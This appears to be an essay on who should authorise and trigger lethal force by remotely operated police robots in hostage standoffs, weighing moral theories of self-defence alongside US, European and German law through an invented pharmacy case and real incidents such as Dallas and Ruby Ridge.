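# Who Decides When a Robot Fires: Remote Authorisation of Lethal Force in Hostage Incidents

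## The hostage incident, the robot and the people who could decide

Remote authorisation of lethal force means deciding from a distance whether a machine may kill a person. The question comes up in policing because officers already drive robots and fly drones into armed standoffs, and machines that can carry cameras can also carry weapons. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*.

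The question of who decides when a robot fires is hardest in hostage incidents. Police can wait out many standoffs, but when an armed man is holding a hostage, the hostage may die while they wait, and a mistaken shot may kill someone who threatened nobody. The people deciding may have only poor video, or none.

### Hostages, barricades and active shooters

Saito, in *When patrol becomes the hostage rescue team*, counts a case as a hostage situation when a suspect unlawfully restrains someone and uses that person's safety, freedom or life to influence the police or a third party. The definition in the New Jersey Attorney General's *Use of Force Policy Addendum C Barricaded Individuals* (2024) is wider and also covers a barricaded person who holds someone as a shield, to help commit a crime, or to injure or terrorise the victim. A man who drags a woman behind a shop counter and asks for nothing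 has therefore taken a hostage under the New Jersey policy, but arguably not under Saito's definition. The wider definition is more useful for questions about lethal force, because a woman with a gun to her head is in the same danger whether or not the gunman has made demands. A hostage incident is therefore one in which a person unlawfully holds another and threatens that person's life or safety.

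A barricaded suspect, by contrast, need not hold a hostage. The LAPD's *Barricaded Suspects/Subjects* (2025) lists four criteria: officers reasonably believe the suspect is armed; they have probable cause to think he took part in a crime or threatens other people's lives; he has cover, or is contained in the open where approaching him might provoke him; and he refuses a lawful arrest. Time usually favours the police in these incidents. The New Jersey Attorney General calls it their "critical ally" and wants the first officers to keep things as they are until help arrives, unless they must act at once to prevent injury or death.

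Owen's *Active Shooter Events* quotes the FBI's definition of an active shooter as someone "actively engaged in killing or attempting to kill people in a populated area". New Jersey exempts active shooter incidents from its barricade policy altogether because officers have to intervene immediately.

A hostage-taker may never start killing, but he can become an active shooter instantly, and officers can confuse the two. A writer on Police1, a news site for police, warns that officers arriving at a hostage call often convince themselves that it is an active threat and needs an active-shooter response. Some calls are hoaxes, and Saito wants patrol officers to learn to recognise "swatting", a false report meant to bring armed police to someone's door.

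### What police robots do in a standoff

Police mostly use ground robots as cameras in places officers would rather not enter. The Congressional Research Service lists their usual jobs as surveying crime scenes, helping with hostage negotiations and defusing bombs, and notes that some robots have delivered smoke grenades or tear gas.

Delivering a telephone is a typical job for a police robot. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2020) describes a siege in which negotiators had tried loudspeakers for several hours without success. Officers then sent a robot to the house with a phone, one of the suspects stepped out to take it, and the negotiators made contact. Robots also open doors and search houses. Police Magazine recounts a standoff in Greensboro in which one robot breached the door of a house and another climbed the porch steps, went in and located the suspect. Small drones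 now do much of the indoor searching. Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs* describes a Denver pilot who used a drone's downdraft to blow a curtain aside, exposing a man who then surrendered.

The New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) describes its robots as having ordinary and thermal cameras, two-way sound and an arm that can lift up to about 20 kilograms. An operator steers by hand from a tablet. The department puts no weapons on the robots, but it can revise that policy. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) claims that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns on the issue.

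The handler operates the robot from a distance and sees the scene through its sensors. A remotely operated robot is a ground or flying machine whose weapon acts only when a person commands it to. An autonomous robot selects a person and fires without a human command at that moment. Pete Blair, a police trainer at Texas State University, insisted after Dallas that a police robot "is not an autonomous unit" (Halcli and Frazee, 2016, *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say*). An operator was controlling it throughout.

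This distinction depends on who or what operates the weapon, not on who or what steers the robot. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested a simulated, unarmed robot that drove itself towards where a model predicted a school shooter would be five seconds later, then distracted him with lights, a siren and smoke. If the same robot carried a gun fired by a human handler, it would be a remotely operated robot as far as lethal force is concerned, even though it drove itself.

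In war, software has reportedly already chosen a target. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage reported that people had programmed the drone to fly towards the area, but that onboard software had picked out the object to attack.

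### An invented case: the pharmacy

The following case is invented. A man in a pharmacy grips a woman by the collar with one hand and holds a dark object in the other. A caller has told the police that the man has a gun, but the police do not know what the object is. An armed, remotely operated robot stands six metres from the pair. Its handler is two kilometres away, watching through its camera. The incident commander, the officer in charge of the police response, sits in a van nearby and cannot see the robot's video. One officer has taken cover outside the front window and can see the two people, though less clearly than the handler can.

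New York police would not allow an operator to be two kilometres away. NYPD operators stay at the scene, and one of the department's robots has a range of about 300 metres. Two kilometres is more realistic for a drone. Police1 describes how Oklahoma City's real-time information centre sent a drone to check a report of what looked like a vehicle submerged in a lake, and its camera showed that the object was a floating portable toilet.

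### The steps inside a decision to fire

"The decision to fire" sounds like a single act. In the pharmacy it comes apart into at least five.

Someone must decide whether to send in the armed robot. At the NYPD, a supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate, and officers log both its operator and the person who authorised its use. Those robots are unarmed, so the supervisor is deciding whether to send in a camera. Whoever sends in an armed robot makes possible a shot that nobody could have taken before, but has not yet approved it. In Britain, the College of Policing's *Use of force, firearms and less lethal weapons* (2013) counts deliberately pointing a firearm at someone as a use of force, but not merely carrying one. If the same rule covered robots, the police would be using force on the man in the pharmacy as soon as the handler aimed the robot's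 gun at him.

Then somebody has to identify the target. That means judging that this man is the hostage-taker, that the object is a weapon and that he is threatening the hostage with it. The caller's report is of limited help. Under the College of Policing's *Armed deployment* (2013), commanders should try to verify what they hear and bear in mind that it may be wrong or rest on an assumption.

Better video does not always settle the matter either. *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) describes a similar incident, without a hostage, that sheriff's deputies faced in Sacramento in June 2026. A drone pilot found a wanted man in a dark corner of a garage, unresponsive and gripping a large knife. The deputies feared that he was lying in wait. They taped a magnet to a drone, flew it to within inches of him and lifted the knife out of his hand. They established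 only afterwards that he was in an altered state of consciousness and had set no ambush. The camera had correctly shown the knife, but it could not show what the man meant to do with it. The pharmacy handler has the same difficulty and also does not know what the object is.

Authorisation is the act of permitting or requiring a use of force, by someone entitled to do so. Triggering is the physical command that makes the weapon fire. The two are already separate in ordinary police shootings. Blair gave the example of a police sniper who gets authorisation before shooting: "The officer is responsible for the shot; the commander for the command." In British practice, the armed officer who faces the threat normally decides whether to shoot, and a commander may authorise the shot only in narrow circumstances, including a hostage siege. Even then, the officer who fires has to explain his own response.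 With a robot, the handler triggers the weapon, and may be relying on the word of someone who can see the relevant facts less well than the handler can.

The last step is aborting the shot. The man may put the object down, or the woman may twist into the line of fire, so somebody must be able to stop the shot until the final instant. That requires a current view of the room, which is separate from the rank needed to permit a killing. A commander who approves the shot from the van will not see the man lower his arm a second later. If only the commander can withdraw the approval, it will remain in force after the reason for it has gone.

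There are good reasons to split these steps among several people. The College of Policing, in its guidance on armed command, treats separation of roles and clarity of responsibility as essential, but these two aims can conflict. The handler may assume that the commander has confirmed the gun from another source, while the commander assumes that the handler can see it, so that nobody has actually checked.

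### Who could hold the authority

Four candidates are available in the pharmacy, and each has something the others lack.

The incident commander knows most about the operation as a whole but cannot see the hostage-taker. In Los Angeles, the tactical team recommends a plan and the incident commander keeps overall responsibility. In New Jersey, the command group must include tactical officers, negotiators and a senior prosecutor, with a mental health professional to consult when one is available. A commander working alongside that group may know that the hostage-taker has just agreed to talk, which no camera would show.

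The handler has the closest view and already controls the trigger. However, that view depends on the equipment, and the NYPD lists restricted camera angles, poor lighting and video transmission faults among the common limitations of such robots.

The officer at the window sees the scene without a video link. He can hear a shout from inside and notice what is happening to either side of the robot's camera view. But he is farther than the robot from the object in the man's hand, and unlike the robot's handler, he may be in danger himself. In New Jersey, the first officer to arrive is the incident commander until someone senior takes over, so he may hold more than one role in the first minutes.

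The remaining candidate is the robot, acting on a release condition, which is a stated fact that must hold before anyone may use authority given in advance. A gun raised to the woman's head would be an obvious one. Police already plan around such conditions for their officers. Saito distinguishes an entry that commanders order from a "conditionally initiated" entry, in which the officers nearest the scene go in because they hear shots or panicked screaming, or see someone present a weapon. With a robot, the machine would check the condition instead of an officer. People would still decide some things, since they would have chosen the condition, installed the software and switched it on. But they would have given up the judgement, at the moment of firing, that the thing in the man's hand is a gun and that he has raised it to her head.

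### Three endings

The pharmacy case can end in three ways, all consistent with what the police know beforehand.

In ending A the gun is real. Authorisation comes in time, the robot fires, and the shot kills the man and saves the woman.

In ending B the object is a phone. The woman had felt faint at the counter, and the man had caught her by the collar and was trying to phone for help. The caller was wrong about the gun, and the robot fires and kills an innocent man.

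In ending C the gun is real, as in A, and the handler asks for approval to fire. The approval comes too late, and the man kills the woman.

The handler could be looking at the same picture in all three incidents until somebody fires. Dropping the request for approval might save the woman in C, but it would also remove a pause in which someone might have recognised the phone in B. The police have to choose a procedure before they know which incident they face.

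## When killing a hostage-taker is justified

Choosing a procedure for firing requires some idea of which shots it should allow. In Ending A, an armed man is about to kill a woman and the robot kills him first. Most people would call that shot right, but their reasons also rule out other shots that look much like it. Philosophers and courts mostly ask whether the man has lost his right not to be killed, whether anything less harmful would save the woman, whether the harm is excessive for what it prevents, and whether he is so close to carrying out the threat that waiting would lose the chance to stop him.

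### Whether a blameless attacker loses his right to life

Parry and Frowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), distinguish two ways of justifying harm. A person is liable to defensive force if he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in another's defence. Under a lesser-evil justification, the person keeps that right, but harming him prevents something so much worse that the harm is permissible. The standard example of a lesser-evil justification is an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.

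In the pharmacy case, one person will die whether or not the robot fires, so shooting the hostage-taker cannot be justified as the lesser evil. If the shot is permissible, that is most likely because he has lost his right not to be shot.

A robber who takes a woman hostage and means to kill her has lost his right not to be killed, according to every main theory. But suppose the hostage-taker is psychotic, believes the woman has come to poison him, and will shoot her unless somebody stops him.

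The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a hostage-taker's state of mind makes no difference to whether he may be killed. He has no right to kill his hostage and will violate her rights if he does, so he has no right against the force that would stop him. Thomson takes the same view of someone blown by the wind down a well onto a person trapped at the bottom. Critics object that a falling stone would then violate rights too, though Thomson's defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties to breach. Helen Frowe raises a harder problem about bystanders, since Thomson would not let a victim kill someone who innocently blocks the way out of a fire. Frowe argues that if a malicious person in the same spot is liable to be killed, and liability does not depend on agency, Thomson cannot consistently forbid killing the innocent one.

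Jeff McMahan thinks only someone morally responsible for a threat is liable to be killed to stop it. Michael Otsuka, who holds a similar view, says responsibility requires a sound mind, control over one's actions and awareness that they are dangerous. The psychotic man is not of sound mind, so on this view he keeps his right not to be killed, much as a bystander would. Kimberly Ferzan goes further and requires the attacker to be blameworthy.

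McMahan argues that, in fairness, someone who knowingly risks other people's lives should bear the harm if things go badly. He applies this even to a careful motorist who loses control of her car, because she knew that driving was risky. He exempts a man who doesn't know that using his phone will set off a bomb. Critics reply that the two differ only in how small a risk each could have foreseen, and that this difference seems too slight to decide who may be killed.

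Jonathan Quong also thinks that only a responsible attacker can be liable, but for him an attacker becomes liable by treating the victim as if she lacked a right that she has. The careful motorist does not do this, and so is not liable. Quong also thinks that people may give their own lives extra weight, so a victim may sometimes kill an attacker who is not liable. That would presumably let the woman in the pharmacy shoot the psychotic man. It is less clear that a police officer, who is a stranger to both of them, could act on her permission.

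A hostage-taker may also fall between the robber and the psychotic. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan, 2016) describes "minimally responsible" threateners, including people who do harm under duress or with a cognitive impairment. McMahan and others hold that an attacker with a partial excuse is liable to less harm than one without. Quong finds this implausible. If two men threaten the same violent mugging and one is acting under mild coercion, he sees no amount of force that a victim could justifiably use against the uncoerced man but not the coerced one.

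McMahan's view would, uncomfortably, require the police in the pharmacy to let a psychotic man kill the woman if they could stop him only by killing him. Its defenders can fairly reply that his death would be as undeserved as hers. But a handler watching through a camera cannot be expected to judge how responsible the man is, and a rule that depended on that judgment would leave some hostages unprotected. Thomson's verdict is easier for police to apply. The man's innocence should still matter, and the best way to reflect it is to require the police to try harder to avoid killing him.

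### Nothing gentler and nothing excessive

Quong cautions against confusing liability with permissibility. A robber may be liable and the police may still have to spare him.

Necessity requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat well enough. At the pharmacy, the police might instead send in a telephone, distract the man, or wait. Only available means count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging availability by the defender's evidence, so an unlocked back door that nobody knows about does not make a shot unnecessary.

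It is hard to say how well a less harmful option must work before killing becomes unnecessary. The encyclopedia gives the example of a victim who has a 90% chance of surviving if he kills his attacker. If breaking the attacker's arm would work only 10% of the time, killing him seems necessary. If it would work 70% of the time, perhaps killing is no longer necessary. The second conclusion is easier to accept if a hostage-taker is psychotic, but hard to accept if he is a robber, because breaking his arm instead of killing him would triple the hostage's chance of dying, from 10% to 30%, for the sake of the man who endangered her.

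Philosophers disagree about whether an unnecessary shot wrongs the person shot. McMahan holds that people are liable to be harmed only when the harm is necessary, so a robber whom the police could have talked into surrendering was not liable to be shot, and the shot wrongs him. Frowe thinks an attacker can be liable to more than the minimum force needed, provided that the force would avert the threat and is proportionate. On her view the unnecessary shot is still impermissible, but it is harder to say that it wrongs the robber. Quong says that even a guilty attacker keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could avoid with little sacrifice of their own.

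Police can also make a killing "necessary" through their own earlier choices. The encyclopedia discusses a victim who has only a gun because he destroyed his Taser or deliberately left it at home. Jonas Haeg argues that such choices do not matter when the attacker is culpable but make killing a blameless attacker harder to justify. A department that arms its robot only with a rifle has made a similar choice. If the robot later faces a psychotic man, the handler may truthfully report that nothing gentler was available, but the department will still have to explain why it provided no alternative.

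Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive compared with the harm it prevents. This is usually easy to satisfy when a hostage's life is at stake. The requirement rules out killing someone to prevent a slap, even if nothing else would prevent it. It would also rule out shooting a man in the pharmacy who was only gripping the woman's collar and posed no serious danger to her.

### How close the threat must be

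Imminence requires that the threat be about to be carried out, so that waiting would lose the chance to stop it. But the last chance to stop a killing can come hours before it. Suppose a hostage-taker promises to kill a hostage at midnight. At eight o'clock he steps in front of the robot, and the police know that he will then retreat into a storeroom that neither officers nor robots can enter. If they wait, they lose their only chance to save the hostage, even though the killing is four hours away.

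*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should drop the imminence requirement. If force is the only way to stop an attack, forbidding it because the attack is not yet imminent leaves the victim with no defence.

The example is weak because it assumes the police know what the man will do. Over four hours he might tire, start talking or let the hostage go, and a prediction that he will kill at midnight can be wrong. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence comes before the act it is meant to prevent, and that scholars have written almost nothing about how probable the act must be. Requiring the threat to be imminent is a crude way to ensure that it is probable enough, because predictions are generally more reliable when the event is near. Police therefore have good reason to keep the requirement, even if there are hypothetical cases in which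 following it leads to the hostage's death.

A hostage-taker with a gun to someone's head can fire in a fraction of a second, so a robot's handler who waits for his finger to move will be too late. The threat may therefore be imminent for three hours while he talks to negotiators, even if he never fires. The imminence requirement is met throughout those hours, so whether the police should keep talking depends only on whether a shot is necessary.

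### Killing, letting die and the danger to the hostage

The police kill the hostage-taker if the robot fires, but if they hold fire and he shoots the hostage, he kills her and the police let her die. Many philosophers hold that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which is why the trolley case troubles people even though diverting the trolley kills one person and saves five.

The distinction matters less when the attacker is liable to harm. On one view, once someone is liable to a harm, it no longer matters whether others cause it or allow it. Many people think that defending an innocent victim is a duty when it does not demand too much of the defender, and police officers have taken on that duty as their job. An officer who chooses not to stop a murder he could safely prevent cannot excuse himself by saying that he killed nobody. The distinction still matters fully when the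 man turns out to be innocent, as in ending B, because the police then kill someone who had lost none of his rights.

The hostage has done nothing to make herself liable to harm, so the case for shooting the hostage-taker does not cover a bullet that passes through him and hits her. McMahan uses "narrow" proportionality for harm to people who are liable to some of it, and "wide" proportionality for harm to people who are not. Wide proportionality is much stricter, and killing one innocent person would be justified only if it saved considerably more than one. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan argues that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than choose a defence that does less harm overall but injures a bystander. A handler choosing a firing angle should likewise accept more harm to the hostage-taker to spare the hostage.

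A better justification for putting the woman at some risk is that the shot is for her benefit. Suppose she has an 80% chance of dying if nobody fires and a 10% chance if the robot does. She would have good reason to want the shot. Several philosophers think a rescuer may not act if the victim validly refuses help, but nobody can ask her privately, and a shout of "don't shoot" with a gun at her head may not be a free choice. This reasoning does not apply to a customer hiding behind the shelves. The shot endangers him for someone else's sake, so it must be justified as the lesser evil, and saving one woman can justify it only if the risk to him is small.

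### American law

US courts treat deadly force by police as a seizure, which must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer had shot a fleeing fifteen-year-old in the back of the head. Wanebo (2018) recounts in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* that the boy was visibly unarmed and had taken ten dollars and a purse from a house. The Supreme Court rejected the common-law rule that police could kill a felon as a last resort to prevent escape. According to Verdict's *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?*, police may now kill a fleeing felon only if they have probable cause to believe he is dangerous to them or to the public, and cannot safely capture him alive. *Garner* does not quite fit a hostage-taker, who is usually cornered rather than fleeing, but its requirement of real danger still matters.

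*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test, which is whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Courts consider what the officer knew at the time, how serious the crime was and what threat the person posed. These factors do not include blame, so American law is closer to Thomson than to McMahan. Wanebo argues that the *Graham* test is based on the assumption that officers make split-second decisions, and he proposes stricter scrutiny when they have time to think.

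In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that courts judging an officer's use of force must consider the whole encounter. Some lower courts had considered only the moment of the threat. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, unable to see inside, fired two shots that killed him. The lower courts in the case ruled for Felix because they considered only the two seconds between the jump and the first shot, when he could reasonably have feared for his life. Earlier events can help either side, because they may make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent.

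The justices expressly left open whether, or how, creating the danger counts against an officer, and did not decide how to weigh Felix's jump onto the car. A similar question would arise if an armed robot rolled into the pharmacy and the man, frightened by it, put his gun to the woman's head. After *Barnes*, a court would have to consider the robot's arrival, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether provoking the man would count against the police.

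### European and international law

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force in defence of a person only when it is "absolutely necessary". The same test applies when police kill someone unintentionally, such as a hostage they hit by accident.

In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied the test to soldiers who had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar. Superiors had told the soldiers that there was a car bomb and that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button. The soldiers saw what looked like movements towards a detonator and fired until the suspects were dead. The suspects were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car contained no bomb. This was a military operation, but police could easily make the same mistake.

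In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights did not fault the soldiers for firing, because they honestly believed, for what seemed good reasons at the time, that they had to shoot to save lives. The court later confirmed in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* that it judges such reasons subjectively. But in *McCann* it found that the United Kingdom had breached Article 2 through the way the authorities ran the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had made too little allowance for error. One soldier had examined the suspects' car from outside and reported a suspect bomb, but the men who fired were told that there definitely was one. The court criticised the authorities for passing on working hypotheses as certainties, which made lethal force almost unavoidable.

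The police at the pharmacy could make the same mistake with a single phone call. If the caller says "I think he's got a gun" and the handler is told "he has a gun", the handler may fire in good faith, and under *McCann* the state may still have violated the man's right to life.

The court dealt with an actual hostage-taking in *Andronicou and Constantinou v. Cyprus* (1997). Lefteris Andronicou was holding his fiancée, Elsie Constantinou, in his flat with a shotgun. Police negotiated with him throughout Christmas Eve. As midnight approached, Constantinou screamed repeatedly that he was going to kill her, and the authorities concluded that he meant to kill her and then himself. They sent in a special unit with tear gas and machine guns. The officers had orders to fire only if her life or their own lives were in danger. According to the government, Andronicou fired twice as they entered, and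 one shot hit Constantinou. Andronicou and Constantinou both died in the operation.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the authorities had used the unit as a last resort. Andronicou had never said that he would kill her at midnight, but the authorities could not reasonably ignore her screams or his earlier violence. The court also refused to judge with hindsight whether they should have used other tactics, such as drugging his food earlier. It found no violation, by five votes to four, according to the Cyprus Mail's *MMAD 'did not use excessive force' in Chlorakas shoot-out*.

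The vote was understandably close. The European Commission of Human Rights, which had examined the case first, thought it a fundamental mistake to send men trained to shoot to kill into a small, badly lit room over a domestic quarrel. One judge of the European Court of Human Rights wrote separately that "absolutely necessary" must mean that no other course of action was possible. Read literally, that test would forbid almost every rescue, because waiting is nearly always possible. A better test is whether any other course offered the hostage a comparable chance of survival.

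Principle 9 of the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) sets a stricter standard for firing to kill than for firing at someone. Police may use firearms against people in a few situations, including defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". A shot meant to stop a hostage-taker before he can pull his trigger will usually be a shot to kill, so it has to meet the stricter standard. According to policinglaw.info, a database on the use of force, German state police laws similarly allow a shot that is almost certain to kill only when it is the sole means of averting an immediate danger to life or limb. The same condition applies to shots that will probably hit uninvolved people.

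In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that the hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The court ruled this way partly because killing the passengers and crew to save others would violate their human dignity by treating them as mere objects, even if they would probably die anyway. The judges also doubted that people on the ground could know enough about what was happening on board. They found no such violation in shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers.

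The ruling would not prevent the police from shooting the man in the pharmacy merely because the woman might be hurt. They would be aiming at him to save her, whereas the air force would have killed the passengers to save other people. But if he wore a bomb that threatened people in the street outside, and the robot could stop him only with an explosive certain to kill her too, the German court's reasoning would not allow the state to deliberately sacrifice her to save them.

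### The robot has no life to defend

One argument against armed police robots is that the threshold for firing must be higher for a robot than for an officer. Officers may shoot partly to protect themselves, but a robot has no life to protect, so only danger to others can justify its shot.

Danger to officers can also justify force. The Cypriot unit's orders covered danger to the officers as well as to the hostage. In a Finnish siege involving an aggressive and paranoid man, police instructions left each officer to decide on the use of force in self-defence, according to a judgment published by Lexploria, a legal database.

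A robot has no life to lose, so if a man alone in a house shoots at it and endangers nobody, he is destroying police property, and the police may not kill him to save it. Its handler, two kilometres away, is in no danger. But officers may be nearby, like the one outside the pharmacy window, and they keep their right to protection even when a robot does the shooting. The "others" in the argument must include them. In Dallas, police used a robot against a cornered gunman who had killed five officers, and Verdict attributes that choice to concern for officer safety.

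The conclusion about a higher threshold does not follow. Removing one reason for shooting leaves fewer situations in which a shot is justified, but it does not make the remaining reason harder to satisfy. The legal test is the same whether the person in danger is an officer or somebody else. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?*, a law blogger applies the same test to a rifle and a robot. Police may try to kill a person if they reasonably believe that he is about to cause someone else's death and that they can stop him only by killing him. Verdict likewise holds that if shooting the Dallas gunman would have been reasonable, using the robot was too.

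The argument is partly right about necessity. An officer six metres from a gunman may have to fire because he cannot risk being shot. With a robot in the same place, the police can let it be shot, move it closer or wait for a better view, so they have more alternatives to exhaust before they kill. An officer who fires too early out of fear for his life may also have an excuse that a handler in a distant room lacks.

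Whether the person who fires is in danger may also matter when the attacker is psychotic. If Quong is right that people may favour their own lives, an officer under attack could kill a blameless man in self-defence even though the man was not liable to be killed. The robot's handler, whose life is not at stake, would need another justification. It might be Thomson's view that the man is liable after all, or some way for the hostage to transfer her own permission to kill him to the police.

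The handler may still fire through the robot when a hostage is about to die, because the danger to the hostage is enough to justify it. If an officer in full body armour, himself in no danger, could rightly shoot the robber to save the woman, then the handler can rightly do so through the robot. The argument for holding fire is strongest when a suspect is barricaded without a hostage, because the robot can often remove the danger to officers by taking their place.

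### Applying the tests to ending A

If the man in ending A is a robber who means to kill the woman, he is liable to be killed on every account above, and killing him is proportionate to saving her life. If he is psychotic, Thomson would still permit the shot, but on McMahan's theory it would kill a man who still had his right not to be killed. American and European courts would focus on the danger he posed.

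Saving the hostage does not prove that the shot was necessary. The man might have accepted a phone from the robot and put the gun down ten minutes later. If the police had reason to think so and the woman could safely have waited, the shot was wrong, even though it saved her from a real gunman. But if he had raised the gun to her head and negotiation had failed, it would be hard to name a less violent option that gave her a comparable chance of survival.

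The outcome also does not show that the handler had good grounds to fire, since he might have seen only a dark object that happened to be a gun. Under *Graham* and *Barnes*, a court would ask what a reasonable officer would have concluded from everything known by then, including the caller's report. Under *McCann*, it would also examine the actions of the people directing the handler, including whether they had told him that the man had a gun or only that someone thought so.

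## Permission, order and standing authority to fire

Suppose the man in the pharmacy does have a gun, and shooting him would pass every moral and legal test. The handler will probably still want approval before firing. The incident commander might say "you may shoot him if you have to", "shoot him", or "if he puts the gun to her head, you may shoot him". People call all three authorising the shot, but they leave the handler with different things to decide.

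If the commander gives permission, the handler still has to judge whether the object is a gun, whether the woman is in danger and whether anything gentler would work. He can decide not to fire without disobeying anyone.

A commander who orders the handler to fire has already concluded that the hostage-taker should be shot. The handler only has to judge whether the line of fire is clear and whether anything has changed since the order. A handler who refuses is disobeying and needs a good reason, such as the order being unlawful.

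With standing authority, the commander decides in advance what would justify a shot, and the handler decides whether it has happened. Whether the handler may refuse to fire depends on the wording. "If he puts the gun to her head, you may fire" is conditional permission, and changing "you may fire" to "fire" makes it a conditional order. A marksman who hears only "you have a green light" could take it either way. Commanders can easily avoid this ambiguity by saying "may" or "must" and stating what has to happen first.

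Human officers often don't need permission to fire. Under American law, an officer who reasonably believes that a man is about to kill a hostage may shoot him without asking a superior. A commander's permission mostly lifts an earlier instruction to hold fire or reassures a marksman who doubts that the law is on his side. Police snipers had such doubts at the Lindt Café siege in Sydney in 2014. A police department could make permission matter much more for a robot by fitting its weapon with a lock that only the commander can open. The robot's handler might then watch a hostage-taker raise a gun to a hostage's head and be unable to fire, although an officer with a rifle in the same spot could lawfully shoot.

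### Who may order the shot in Germany

In German police law, a shot meant to kill as the last way of saving a life is called a *finaler Rettungsschuss*, or "final rescue shot". The Local's *The extensive new powers to be given to Berlin police* (2025) gives a hostage in immediate mortal danger as a typical case. Bavaria was the first state to authorise such shots, a year after terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Twelve of the sixteen states allowed them by 2005, according to DW's *German Police Limbo Over Shooting-to-Kill* (2005).

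The states disagreed about who should decide. Several, including Berlin, left the choice to the individual officer and did not let superiors order him to kill a hostage-taker. DW reports that some legislators were wary of letting a senior police officer give an order that might amount to a death sentence.

This is puzzling at first, because the city's law on direct force, as it appears in Police and Human Rights Resources' *State Police Laws 2004* (2016), otherwise obliged Berlin officers to use force when their superiors ordered it. The likely explanation is that Berlin had no statute allowing the police to shoot to kill. An earlier bill in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, described the police as having no legal basis for the final rescue shot and proposed to supply one.

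An officer in Berlin could still rely on the ordinary criminal law, which lets anyone defend another person against an imminent unlawful attack. That law protects the person who fires, but it does not obviously give the state a power to use force. According to a commentary on Hesse's police law published by Boorberg, the model police law that Hesse followed preserves the effect of the self-defence rules in civil and criminal cases but requires a separate basis in public law for official force. It is hard to see how a superior could order an officer to exercise a right that the officer holds as a private person. A statute on the final rescue shot removes that obstacle, but a state that wants to leave the decision to the officer must then exempt the shot from the general duty to obey.

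The law has changed since 2005. The police union GdP (2019) counted thirteen states that regulated the shot by statute. policinglaw.info describes the lethal-shot rule as common to all sixteen, which was wrong about Berlin, at least until recently. According to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2025), the transcript of a Berlin parliamentary committee meeting in September 2025, a sponsor of a large police reform said the city would finally regulate police use of firearms in these cases. He said politicians should back the police on hard questions and give them clear rules. The Local reported that the planned clause would cover even dangerous people who were minors. The parliament has since passed a police reform, as heise online's *Berlin* reports, but it is less clear whether a Berlin commander may now order the shot.

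DW's account of who may give orders is also not a reliable guide to the other states today, because at least five of them have police laws dating from 2019 or 2020. According to policinglaw.info, every state except Baden-Württemberg and Saxony has rules on following orders to use force, but such general rules do not settle whether a superior may order a killing.

A German officer given a valid order to fire must still use some judgement. Germany's federal law on direct force forbids officers to carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. In Bavaria, administrative rules in Gesetze Bayern's *Zu Art. 66 (Allgemeine Vorschriften für den Schusswaffengebrauch)* require an officer to check necessity and proportionality with special care before shooting at anyone. Guidelines published by Justiz Bremen also limit who may give the order, since they bar German prosecutors from giving the police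 orders about averting a danger.

The merit of Berlin's old arrangement was that the officer who could see the hostage-taker made the decision, and nobody could make him kill against his judgement. But he also bore sole responsibility for the shot. A commander could tell him that negotiations had just collapsed, but could not take on that responsibility by ordering him to fire. In the pharmacy, I would still favour the officer's choice over a commander's order, because the commander cannot see the hostage-taker.

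### Ruby Ridge and "could and should"

In August 1992, deputy US marshals watching the cabin of Randy Weaver, a fugitive on a firearms charge, got into a gunfight near Ruby Ridge, Idaho. A deputy marshal and Weaver's fourteen-year-old son died. The FBI sent its Hostage Rescue Team, although nobody was holding a hostage, and officials wrote special rules for its snipers. Under these rules, before any call to surrender, the snipers "could and should" use deadly force against any armed adult man they saw outside the cabin, provided the shot did not endanger children.

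These rules were a standing authority with a very poor release condition. Carrying a rifle outside a cabin in Idaho is not a threat to anyone's life, so a sniper could correctly judge that the condition was met and still have no good reason to kill. The wording also made it hard to tell whether he had a choice, because "could" gives permission while "should" comes close to an order.

The next day the sniper Lon Horiuchi fired twice. His first shot wounded Weaver. His second, aimed at Weaver's friend Kevin Harris as he ran back to the cabin, went through the door, killed Weaver's wife Vicki and wounded Harris. Nobody had yet called on the family to surrender. Horiuchi later testified that he fired the first shot under the FBI's ordinary policy because he thought the man was about to shoot at a helicopter. The special rules may therefore not have caused that shot.

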